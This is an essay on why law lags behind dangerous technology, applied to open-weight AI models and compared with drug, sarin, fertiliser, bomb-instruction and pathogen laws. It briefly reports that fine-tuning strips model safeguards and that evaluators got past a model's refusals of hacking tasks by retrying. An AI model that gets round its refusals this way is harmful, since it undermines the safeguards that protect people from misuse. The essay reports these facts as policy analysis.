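# Legal delay in regulating dual-use AI capabilities and model weights

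## What legal delay is, and why legislatures wait

Legal delay is the time between the discovery of a danger, or an incident that reveals it, and a binding, enforceable rule against it. Rules for chemicals, pathogens, firearms and software have all been delayed in this way, and rules for artificial intelligence are being delayed now. Some delay is ordinary, because legislators need to know what a technology does before they can write sensible rules for it. Many technologies never need rules of their own. Delay matters when serious harm occurs before a rule is in place.

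Scholars call the tendency of law to lag behind technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, gave a standard account of it in "The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law" (2011), which traces the gap to two causes. Legislators tend to draft statutes on the assumption that technology will stay roughly the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. On that account, the gap can widen even when a technology is not speeding up.

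Binding rules in the United States include statutes, which legislatures pass, and agency rules, which government agencies make under powers that statutes give them. A president can also issue binding instructions to the executive branch, called executive orders, which the next president can cancel. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report from a Brussels think tank by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes one such reversal. Joe Biden's 2023 order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, and Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A company's voluntary promise does not end a legal delay, because no authority can enforce it.

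### Dual-use capabilities and model weights

A dual-use capability is something a technology can do that serves both legitimate work and serious harm. The usual AI example is finding flaws in software. Defenders do this to repair the flaws and attackers do it to break in, and both may run the same model with nearly the same instructions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research organisation that measures AI progress, includes a case from October 2026 involving the Firefox browser. Repairs to Firefox can become public before users receive the update that contains them. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such repairs into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Security workers routinely study repairs to understand the flaws behind them, so a law that banned the skill outright would also take it away from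 the people who repair software.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model has learned. Anyone who has the file containing them can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. With hosted access, people instead use a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. A developer that offers only hosted access can watch for misuse, ban users, add safeguards after release, or withdraw the model.

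Publishing a model's weights permanently ends all of that. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible when a model has dangerous capabilities. It also describes the benefits of open weights. People can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to their own task. Nobody else can change or discontinue the copy they use. Some safety research is impossible without the weights.

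The file is awkward for a legislature to write rules about. A copy costs almost nothing to make and works as well as the original, so seizing one copy achieves little. Users can also remove safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data. Özcan and colleagues explain that this can change its behaviour with little money or effort. Sometimes users can get past a refusal without fine-tuning. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks that AISI set it, the testers did so by trying again a few times. Private contracts do not solve the problem either. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but they were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

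US export controls generally do not cover information that is already public, a rule known as the published exclusion. Publishing a dangerous file makes it impossible to recall and may therefore also put it outside one of the main bodies of law on dangerous technology.

A model can go from restricted access to open weights within months. In August 2026, Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked it as the top open-weight model for cyber capabilities.

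### Five dates, and the drug law of 1938

People who say that a law came "within months" and people who say that it came "years late" are often describing the same law from different starting points. Five dates make the count comparable across cases:

1. Capability shown: the day from which people outside a small circle could know that the technology could do the harm.
2. Triggering incident: the specific event that lawmakers cite as the reason for a new law.
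3. Enactment: the signature or final vote.
4. Entry into force: the day the text takes legal effect, which may come much later.
5. First enforceable duty or enforcement: the first day on which an authority can penalise someone for a breach, or the first case in which one does.

Legal delay is the time from either the first or the second date to the fifth. The choice of starting date can change its length enormously, as it does for the American drug law of 1938.

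A bill to replace the weak federal drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, opens with what happened next. In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a widely used drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and smell of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" and cleared it. Massengill sent 633 crates around the country, mainly for prescription to children. About a month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, and a laboratory of the American Medical Association became the first to test the product for toxicity. It found diethylene glycol, a deadly compound common in antifreeze.

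The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to recover the drug. By the time they had retrieved the remaining 234 gallons, more than 100 people had died. Selling an untested poison as medicine had broken no federal rule. The FDA could legally seize the drug because it was mislabeled. An "elixir" by definition contained alcohol, and this one did not.

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following summer. It widened the FDA's powers to inspect factories and seize products, and required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

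| Date | The 1938 Act |
|---|---|
| Capability shown | By 1933, when the reform bill came before Congress |
| Triggering incident | Deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 |
| Enactment | 25 June 1938 |
| Entry into force | The same day for the section on new drugs; a year later for most of the rest |
| First enforceable duty | 25 June 1938: no new drug on the market without a safety application |

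The delay was about eight months if counted from the deaths and five years if counted from the bill. The first of the five dates is the hardest to pin down, here and in most cases, because "known" is a matter of degree. Congress had notice in 1933 that the old law let dangerous medicines through, but not that a solvent in a children's remedy would prove it.

The Act also reflected the disaster that prompted it. It covered poisonous drugs but not ineffective ones, and it gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a new drug. Those limits stood until 1962, when, as *Certified Safe* recounts, the thalidomide disaster led Congress to extend the period to 180 days and require clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety. Most of thalidomide's victims lived abroad. Congress had passed the original Act eight months after people died, but it took another 24 years and a second disaster to strengthen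 it.

### Why early bills stall

Regulators often wait on purpose. Margan gives two reasons in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries. Published rules are hard to change, so regulators want to understand a technology fully before writing them, and some inventions fail before anyone needs a rule for them. A legislature that regulated every promising prototype would spend much of its time on products that never reached a customer.

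The problem with this policy is known as Collingridge's dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily change a technology while it is young, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought of control as getting steadily harder, but with open-weight models part of it ends on the day the weights are published. The developer can withhold the file until then, but afterwards neither the developer nor any government can collect the copies.

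A legislature that has decided to act still has to pass a bill. In the US Congress, that normally requires a committee vote in each chamber, a vote on each floor, sixty votes in the Senate to end debate, agreement between the chambers on one text, and the president's signature. Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one of these points. Some bills would also preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter, which can lead a state that likes its own law to oppose a federal bill it might otherwise support.

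Enactment may not settle the rules, because many statutes leave the detail to an agency. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026, *Harvard Journal on Legislation*) draws on decades of writing about the "ossification" of agency rulemaking. Agencies must analyse costs and benefits, answer public comments and satisfy reviewers elsewhere in government, and their lawyers draft rules expecting a lawsuit. As a result, the gap between the third date and the fifth can be long.

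Legislatures also have limited attention. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, and AI was one subject among hundreds. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained how an issue rises to the top of the agenda. He described three mostly separate streams: problems that people have noticed, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and who holds which office. Occasionally the three meet and a policy window opens, usually briefly, and somebody who has been waiting with a finished proposal attaches it to the current problem. This fits 1938 well. The reform bill was five years old, and the deaths supplied a problem that Congress could not ignore.

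Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time as the public. The last condition matters because insiders otherwise decide among themselves how serious a problem is. The poisonings of 1937 met every part of the definition. A test result showing that an AI model can write attack code meets very little of it, because there is no victim, specialists hear of it first, and another such result may follow next month. Researchers can thoroughly document this kind of danger without opening a policy window. A separate statistical literature examines how regularly even real incidents lead to laws.

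The balance of interests also favours delay. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with much at stake will organise, while a large group whose members each have a little at stake mostly will not. A drug manufacturer in 1935 could work out what a safety test would cost, but the children whom such a test would have saved two years later could not know they were at risk. Margan describes a modern variant in which a company grows quickly in a legal grey area until its users become a lobby and a ban is politically impossible.

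Dickinson uses Olson for nearly the opposite purpose, to show that when legislatures do act, big technology companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Both readings can be right, because the theory predicts that the industry gets its way, which may mean no law in one year and a law that burdens smaller rivals in another.

Lack of expertise is another reason for delay. Marchant argued in 2020, in a passage that Dickinson quotes, that today's regulators lack the legal powers, knowledge and money to oversee any one of these technologies in full. They turn to the industry for help, but its own interests influence what it chooses to explain. The problem is in one way worse in AI than it was with medicines, because an outside chemist could test a bottle of the elixir, whereas an outside researcher cannot examine the weights of a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

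### The case for waiting

In "Recurring Dilemmas" (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses sorted the legal problems that technological change creates into four kinds. A technology may enable new conduct that needs a special rule. It may leave people unsure how an existing rule applies. It may cause an existing rule to cover too much or too little, and the drug law of 1906 covered too little. Or it may make a rule obsolete because the practice behind it has disappeared. If a new danger creates none of these problems, existing law already deals with it and there is no legal delay to measure.

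Dickinson thinks this is the usual situation, and his article defends legislative patience. Fraud law still applies when a chatbot helps to commit the fraud. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) give other examples in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. If an autonomous system injures someone, a court can ask whether the design was defective, whether the warnings were adequate and whether an operator was careless, as courts have long done with industrial machinery. If a company goes on publishing a false and damaging statement that it knows its model produced, defamation law already applies.

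Part of the argument for waiting is that lawmakers who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, while a court decides a dispute after the facts have come out, and the lawsuit itself brings more of them to light. Dickinson ties this to the distinction between a rule, such as a posted speed limit, and a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably. A rule is easy to follow but hard to write, because somebody must settle its content in advance. A standard postpones that work until a real case arrives, which is more useful the faster the facts change.

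Dickinson's main example of hasty legislation is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers breaking into government systems. A 1996 amendment extended it to nearly every computer on the internet. Once people used computers all day, its ban on exceeding "authorized access" could be read as making it a federal offence to check personal email at work against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021. The example is a good warning against haste, but it is in tension with his larger thesis, because the Act went wrong largely through the kind of broad, open-ended wording that he more or less recommends.

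AI provides an example of the opposite fault, since a threshold meant to single out extreme cases can come to cover ordinary ones within a few years. Lawmakers have tended to place duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They usually identify these companies by a training compute threshold, which applies the law to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and sometimes also by revenue. In 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, no existing model had passed the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. By September 2025, Dickinson and Frazier were complaining that the threshold in bills from California and New York covered, or soon would cover, many more models than the drafters intended.

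Dickinson also raises an objection that applies directly to the 1938 Act. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, it gets the blame. If it delays a drug that would have saved people, those deaths go unnoticed, because nobody can count the patients who died without the treatment. The agency will therefore lean towards caution even where caution leads to more deaths. Anyone who proposes drug approval as the model for AI has to address this bias, and counting the deaths from bad drugs is not enough to do so.

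Still, his history does not test the hard case, where the harm is real. Apart from the elevator, his examples are mostly media: the printing press, the novel, magazines that supposedly rotted the brain, and the comic books that brought publishers before a Senate subcommittee in 1954. The feared harm in these cases was vague or imaginary, so a legislature that did nothing would have lost little. The elixir, however, killed people. The general law of 1937 allowed a bereaved family to sue Massengill, but the possibility of a lawsuit did not lead the company to test the product.

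### When waiting costs more

The reply to Dickinson is that the price of waiting depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A little notation makes the point clearer. Let *h* be the expected harm from one month of exposure to a danger, *d* the number of months a legislature waits, and *g* the benefit of the better law that it writes because it waited. For a product that inspectors can pull from the shelves, waiting is worthwhile when

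*g* > *h* × *d*.

The exposure ends when the rule arrives. Now suppose that at the start of those *d* months somebody publishes a dangerous file, and that copies stay in use for a further *L* months after the law passes. The condition becomes

*g* > *h* × (*d* + *L*).

No later statute can make *L* much shorter. FDA inspectors could recover 234 gallons of the elixir because each bottle was in one place at a time, but model weights can't be recovered this way. The size of the harm affects *h*. Lawsuits deter a company only up to the value of what it owns, and the damages from a disaster that killed thousands of people would exceed most defendants' assets, even if the victims' families could find the person who had downloaded the model.

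Özcan and colleagues conclude that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because people may discover a dangerous threshold only after the release. They acknowledge that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not occurred when they wrote, in July 2025. *h* is therefore uncertain, and a sceptic may fairly object that the whole argument depends on a quantity nobody has measured. If *h* is tiny, multiplying it by a long period may still give a modest number.

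Bad laws also last. Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky" because businesses arrange themselves around the text, and inertia keeps it in place after its reasons have gone. But they propose ways for a legislature to plan for its own mistakes. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless lawmakers renew it. A sunrise clause delays its effect until, for example, the agency has the staff to enforce it. A compulsory review is a later assessment of whether the law reduced the harm. They doubt that politicians will show the patience these devices need. Even so, lawmakers can recover from a mistaken statute that has an expiry date, whereas nobody can take back weights that should not have been released. This difference is the best reason for treating dangerous weights differently from comic books.

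Even when passed early, a national law has limited reach abroad. Axios observed in August 2026 that some American laboratories were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese laboratories pressed ahead with open-weight models tuned for cyber tasks. If a statute stops the release of model weights at home and equivalent weights appear abroad a few months later, it has achieved little more than a few months' delay.

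### The speed of law against the open-weight lag

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and measures the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier in November 2025, scored 153.5.

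Other estimates differ somewhat. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. The lag is longer for hacking alone. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026, while AISI had found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for the previous year's models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, with the caveat that private testers often run open models through outside companies, whose service may degrade the results.

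The most recent figures are compatible, although they look contradictory. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leaders on 3 December. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the same model 47 points on another index, against 65 for the leader, and reports that chip controls could stretch the Chinese lag to nine months. A lag in days measures how long ago the leaders had a given score, so a sudden jump by the leaders widens the gap in points immediately but the lag in days only later.

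AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Legislators have the same time to prepare but are badly placed to use it, because legislation usually takes longer. The five years between the first drug bill and the 1938 Act were fifteen times the average lag. The eight months between the deaths and the signature were twice the average lag, even though Congress already had a long-debated bill.

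If a legislature began work on the day a closed model showed a dangerous capability and managed to match the pace of 1938, it would finish about four months after a typical open-weight equivalent had appeared. For hacking, the law would be a month or two late, and on the longest estimate of the lag between closed and open models, it might arrive just in time. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models of similar ability can run on a consumer graphics card within a year. A rule for data centres would not cover them there. The new statute could still govern the next release and punish people who misused the last one, but they would already have copies of the weights.

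## Two chemical attacks of 1995 and the laws that followed

On 20 March 1995 a Japanese sect released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. On 19 April Timothy McVeigh, a former American soldier, destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made mostly from fertiliser, killing 168 people. Japan's ban on the gas took effect six weeks after the attack, compared with the eight months that Congress had needed in 1938. Thirty years after the Oklahoma City bombing, the United States still had no enforceable federal rule on who may buy the fertiliser.

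### Matsumoto, an attack that produced no law

The sect, Aum Shinrikyo, had already killed people with the same nerve agent, sarin, almost nine months before the Tokyo attack. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to produce sarin in bulk, and Japan's Ministry of Justice dates the sect's sarin plant from November 1993 to December 1994. On 27 June 1994, members used a sprayer fitted to a vehicle to release sarin at housing for court employees in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. The sect was in a property dispute there, and Asahara wanted to kill the judges before they could rule against him. The attack killed eight people and injured about 140, according to the ministry's *松本サリン事件* ("The Matsumoto Sarin Incident").

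A local laboratory identified sarin in pond water the next day. According to a document published by Japan's Cabinet Office, the chemist could not believe the result and sent the sample to a national institute, and the public learned that the chemical was sarin only after a week. Police then questioned the innocent man who had first reported the attack, because he kept an unusual collection of chemicals at home.

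Japanese law gave the police little basis for acting. Smith (1995) points out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Tool for Combating Chemical Terrorism* that Japan had no law against producing chemical weapons. Its *Poisonous and Deleterious Substances Control Act* (1950) was a health measure for substances named in its tables. Using sarin on people was murder, and according to ICSA, an association that studies cults, prosecutors eventually charged the building of the sarin plant as preparation for murder. That charge required proof that somebody planned to kill, whereas a ban on production would have made the plant itself illegal.

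Victor Sidel, a physician whose commentary appeared alongside Smith's, thought that such a ban might have prevented the Tokyo attack, because it would have let police investigate the earlier use of sarin intensively. He may be right, but the missing law was only part of the problem. According to the Cabinet Office document, police had six matters by the end of 1994 that could have justified searching Aum's premises. But they lacked legal grounds to search every site at once, and the sect's status as a religious body made them hesitate.

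On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri* published a scoop about sarin that alarmed the police and the sect. Asahara ordered his chemists to destroy their stock, which included about 20 litres of sarin. Some of the ingredients remained, and the sect later used them to make more sarin.

The most likely reason Matsumoto did not lead to a statute is that for months it looked like one man's crime. It had victims and a location, as a focusing event must, but a suspect with a shelf of chemicals gave no reason to think that an organisation was preparing to kill thousands. A bill that would close the gap was also on its way, because Japan had signed a treaty that required one, so a legislator who noticed the problem in 1994 could reasonably have waited for it.

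### Six weeks from Tokyo to a ban

Asahara expected a police raid and ordered the subway attack to prevent it. Five members boarded five trains in the morning rush hour and pierced plastic bags of sarin with sharpened umbrellas. They killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, according to the Ministry of Justice's *地下鉄サリン事件* ("The Subway Sarin Incident"). A fourteenth victim died of the after-effects in 2020.

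Two days later, 2,500 officers raided 25 of the sect's sites, but even then they relied on a kidnapping warrant. *Day 1*, a news digest compiled during the investigation, describes officers carrying away thousands of gallons of chemicals while the police maintained that they were not investigating the gas attack.

Japan then passed two overlapping laws within a month. The *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995), dated 5 April, implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had opened for signature in January 1993. The convention requires each member to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Sixteen days is very little time to draft and pass a law of this length, but the convention had already settled much of its content.

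The other was the Sarin Act, formally the *Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances* (1995). Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed it on 19 April, the day of the Oklahoma City bombing. From 1 May it banned making, importing, possessing or transferring sarin.

The Diet may have wanted the Sarin Act because the earlier treaty law was written for military weapons. Japanese Law Translation's English text of the treaty law defines chemical weapons as shells, rockets and other listed weapons loaded with toxic chemicals, and a plastic bag of sarin is hard to fit into that definition. But the treaty law separately required permits for sarin, so much of the Sarin Act duplicated it.

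Passing the Sarin Act so quickly left a flaw in it. *Day 41*, a later instalment of the same digest, reported that the Act also restricted trade in sarin's raw materials, and criticised it for making no allowance for the fact that these were common industrial chemicals. Japan also changed the limits on police action against religious organisations, according to NCJRS, an American library of criminal-justice research.

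### The fertiliser rule that never came

Farmers spread ammonium nitrate on fields, and mining companies use it as an explosive. It was also the main explosive in McVeigh's bomb. In April 1996, a year after the bombing, Congress passed an antiterrorism act that included new provisions on dangerous pathogens. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the act also ordered the Treasury to study whether explosive materials could be marked, made inert or licensed. It did not restrict sales of the fertiliser.

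The Secure Handling of Ammonium Nitrate Act became law in December 2007, twelve years and eight months after the bombing, as a section of a large spending law. It required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate the chemical's sale and transfer. DHS already ran a security programme for high-risk chemical facilities, which covered ammonium nitrate in explosive form. That programme did not control sales (Occupational Health & Safety, *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program*, 2008), so a plant that had to guard its stock might still be free to sell it to a stranger.

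DHS asked for preliminary comments in October 2008 and published a full proposal, the *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, in August 2011. Every buyer and seller would apply for a registration number, and the government would check each applicant against its database of suspected terrorists. Before each sale, the seller would ask for the number and a photo identity card and have to refuse anyone without them, unless a registered buyer had authorised that person as an agent. Sellers would keep records for two years and report any theft or loss within 24 hours.

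DHS then held public meetings. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a study of bomb ingredients in 2017. In 2019 DHS released a technical report from Sandia National Laboratories and invited comments on it. In November 2025, almost eighteen years after the Act became law, CISA, the responsible agency, still described the programme as "proposed" on its web page *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* and listed no final rule.

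DHS did not issue the rule after a second disaster either. In April 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, a small town in Texas, and killed 15 people. Registering buyers would not have prevented the explosion, because the depot held the chemical lawfully. But the explosion showed how dangerous the material was when DHS already had a complete proposal pending.

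Since then, federal control has weakened. Congress let the facility security programme lapse in late July 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration withdrew a pending revision of the programme's rules. Chemical Facility Security News (2025), a specialist blog, had predicted that such a withdrawal would amount to admitting that the programme was dead, but it became less sure when the administration withdrew 15 pending documents from across the government in about two weeks.

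### The law on bomb-making instructions

Congress did pass one law in the 1990s on bomb-making instructions. Senator Dianne Feinstein wanted to ban distributing them for criminal use. An early version, in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997*, applied to anyone who intended or knew that the information would be used for almost any federal crime. The Senate passed the measure twice by unanimous consent, and House and Senate negotiators removed it both times, according to the debate on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997). The second time, they agreed to a Justice Department study instead.

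The obstacle was the First Amendment, which protects the publication of most information, including dangerous information. The Department of Justice's study, *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997), distinguished publishing instructions to the world from helping a particular criminal. It found that the instructions were easy to obtain and existing law was incomplete, and it supported a new offence with a narrower mental element. A paper from the White House's Domestic Policy Council acknowledged that the narrower version was more likely to survive in court but would allow prosecutors to bring fewer cases.

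Congress enacted the narrower version in August 1999 as 18 U.S.C. 842(p). It covers teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, and it creates two offences:

- **Intent, 842(p)(2)(A).** The speaker intends that somebody use the information for a federal crime of violence. The audience can be the general public.
- **Knowledge, 842(p)(2)(B).** The speaker gives the information to a person and knows that this person intends to use it for such a crime. The speaker need not share the aim.

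"Knowledge" here means knowing what another person currently intends. A guess that some reader will eventually misuse a manual is not enough. *U.S. v. Coronado*, an earlier prosecution, draws on the Justice Department's report for this definition.

The most detailed treatment of the knowledge offence is *United States v. Christopher Arthur* (2025), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Arthur sold manuals on improvised explosives. After the FBI found pipe bombs matching his designs at a customer's home, it sent an informant to him. The informant said that federal agents had visited his own house and that he wanted to be ready when they returned. Arthur spent three hours teaching the informant to defend the house with explosives. He received 20 years in prison for the teaching and five more for illegal weapons.

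The court upheld the law by two votes to one because, it held, such teaching is an integral part of the other person's crime. Judge Gregory dissented, writing that the law punishes speakers for what their listeners intend, and that a physics lecturer who received a threatening letter from a student might have to cancel a class on combustion. The majority replied that guilty knowledge is harder to prove than he supposed. In 26 years, there had been hardly any prosecutions for the knowledge offence.

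This law fits general-purpose AI models poorly. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that can explain how to build a bomb. The intent offence can cover publication to the whole world, but only if the developer intends the bombing. The knowledge offence requires a particular recipient whose plans the developer knows, and a developer knows nothing about most of the people who download the weights.

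Learning of a plan later would not change this. The Fourth Circuit imagined a man who sends a bomb-making book to ten people and later hears from one of them that he intends to use it. The sender has committed no offence, because he did not know of the plan when he sent the book. A developer who published weights in January and heard of a downloader's plot in June would apparently be in the same position.

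Hosted access fits the offence a little better, because the company supplies each answer on request. A user may announce a plan to bomb a courthouse and receive instructions in reply, but the offence requires a person who knows of the plan, and usually no employee has read the conversation. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if staff had read a flagged conversation and left the account open. Courts sometimes infer knowledge from deliberate ignorance, as Gregory noted, so a company that chose not to look could also face some risk.

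The law applies much more easily to a model's users. Someone who gets instructions from a chatbot and passes them to a would-be bomber commits the same offence as Arthur. But the offence covers only explosives and other weapons, so it excludes help with computer hacking.

### Why the delays differed

| Date | Japan's treaty law | Sarin Act | 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Ammonium Nitrate Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
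| Capability shown | Decades earlier, in war | 27 June 1994, Matsumoto | Before 1995, in published manuals | 19 April 1995 at the latest |
| Triggering incident | None; a treaty duty | 20 March 1995, Tokyo | 19 April 1995, Oklahoma City | 19 April 1995, Oklahoma City |
| Enactment | 5 April 1995 | 19 April 1995 | 17 August 1999 | 26 December 2007 |
| Entry into force | May 1995 | 1 May 1995 | 17 August 1999 | 26 December 2007 |
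| First enforceable duty | May 1995 | 1 May 1995 | 17 August 1999 | None by November 2025 |

The delay before the Sarin Act was ten months, rather than six weeks, if counted from the Matsumoto attack, but that is still short by American standards.

Japan acted quickly partly because it had a text ready. The treaty gave officials an agreed list of prohibited acts before the attack on Tokyo. But a prepared text saves drafting time only once politicians want to act. The United States had signed the same treaty in 1993, and in August 1995 its Senate, which Sidel called "exceptionally slow", had still not approved it. Feinstein's proposal also existed in writing for years before it became law, and DHS has had a complete fertiliser rule on paper since 2011. Japanese politicians had strong reasons to act, because the sect's leader was still free and another gas release, at Yokohama station, sent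 hundreds of people to hospital on the day of the vote.

Lawful use is a better explanation. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory has a legitimate reason to own sarin, so the Diet could simply ban it. Ammonium nitrate has too many lawful buyers to ban, so regulating it requires registration, identity checks and exceptions to separate those buyers from bombers. Japan's treaty law supports this explanation. Kubo (2013), an official at the Japanese economy ministry, writes that the law requires a permit or approval to make sarin and strictly regulates it from production through transport and use to disposal. Companies only have to report quantities of phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which are poisonous but used by industry in large amounts. The Diet wrote both sets of rules in the same month, as part of the same law, yet chose much lighter ones for the chemicals that factories needed.

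The evidence on farm and industry interests is weaker. Greenhouse Management's *Proposed ammonium nitrate security program announced* listed farmers, agricultural retailers, landscapers, and construction and mining companies among those the rule would affect. Olson's theory predicts that such groups will organise against it. The list does not prove that they stopped the rule, and they did not stop Congress from passing the Act.

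The difficulty of rulemaking can help explain only the delay after 2007. Both the Sarin Act and 842(p) are criminal bans, which police and prosecutors could use as soon as they took effect. The Ammonium Nitrate Act instead required DHS to design a national registry and then justify it. According to the Mercatus Center's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, a summary by an American research centre that studies regulation, the 2011 proposal ran to more than 52,000 words and put a money value on its costs but not on its benefits. The main benefit would be preventing a bombing, and no one can say how likely that bombing was, so the rule is hard to defend in a system that compares costs with benefits. This difficulty does not fully excuse the delay, because DHS had already finished a rule for chemical facilities that covered more than 300 substances.

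## Dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA in the United States

The antiterrorism act of April 1996 ordered only a study of bomb materials such as fertiliser, but its section 511 regulated transfers of listed pathogens, and the first duties applied within a year. The section did not cover possession, which Congress regulated only after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. No known attack has used made-to-order DNA, and no federal statute requires the companies that sell it to check what they are making.

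### Plague bacteria by mail

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used somebody else's credentials to order the bacterium that causes plague from the American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland repository that supplies microorganisms to laboratories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Citizen Scientists Attract Attention of Authorities*, he might have succeeded if he had not telephoned a few days later to ask about his shipment. The employee who took the call became suspicious and alerted the authorities. The bacteria arrived at Harris's home, and federal agents came the next day. Three vials of the freeze-dried bacteria were in the glove compartment of his car.

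It was less clear what crime Harris had committed. He was first charged with receiving stolen property, which carried at most 18 months in jail and a $2,500 fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. Congress had outlawed biological weapons in 1989, but the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* explains that the offence covered possession of an agent "for use as a weapon". Harris said he was researching a book on defence against germ warfare. To convict him of fraud, prosecutors had to prove only that he had deceived the supplier to get the bacteria, and not, as a weapons charge would have required, that he planned to use them as a weapon.

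Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. He received 18 months' probation and an order to stop saying he worked for the CIA, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*. Japanese police had faced much the same difficulty with Aum's sarin plant.

In February 1998 the FBI arrested Harris again, in Las Vegas, with what it believed was anthrax but was actually a harmless vaccine. The Justice Department (1998) moved to dismiss the new charges and pursued him only for violating his probation.

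### Transfers in 1996, possession in 2002

Section 511 probably resulted from both the Harris case and the Oklahoma City bombing. The official history in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* attributes it to the Harris case, but Harris had hurt nobody, and a near miss seldom produces a federal law by itself. The bombing had already put an antiterrorism bill before Congress, and the pathogen provisions became part of it.

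Congress stated in the section's findings, preserved in notes to the U.S. Code, that both the transfer and the possession of dangerous agents needed regulation, but the working provisions dealt with transfers. They required the health secretary to list dangerous agents and write rules for moving them. From 15 April 1997, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *New Federal Provisions to Regulate Hazardous Substances*, anyone who wanted to send or obtain a listed agent had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which could inspect the premises. A supplier could no longer fill an order like Harris's on the basis of a letterhead alone. But a laboratory that already had the bacteria did not have to register if it did not send them anywhere.

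The reason for the omission is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that a possession rule is more burdensome, because it requires every laboratory in the country to search its collections, while a transfer rule affects laboratories only when they ship something.

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and to two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Because the 1996 rules tracked only transfers, the government had no complete list of laboratories that held the bacterium.

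Congress first responded with the USA PATRIOT Act of 26 October 2001, which barred certain people, including convicted felons and fugitives, from possessing listed agents. The act also made it a crime for anyone to hold a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justified, so prosecutors no longer had to prove a planned attack. An early text of the ban on listed agents in the U.S. Code defines them by citing the government's existing list under section 511. Congress could therefore impose that ban without waiting for an agency to decide which organisms were dangerous.

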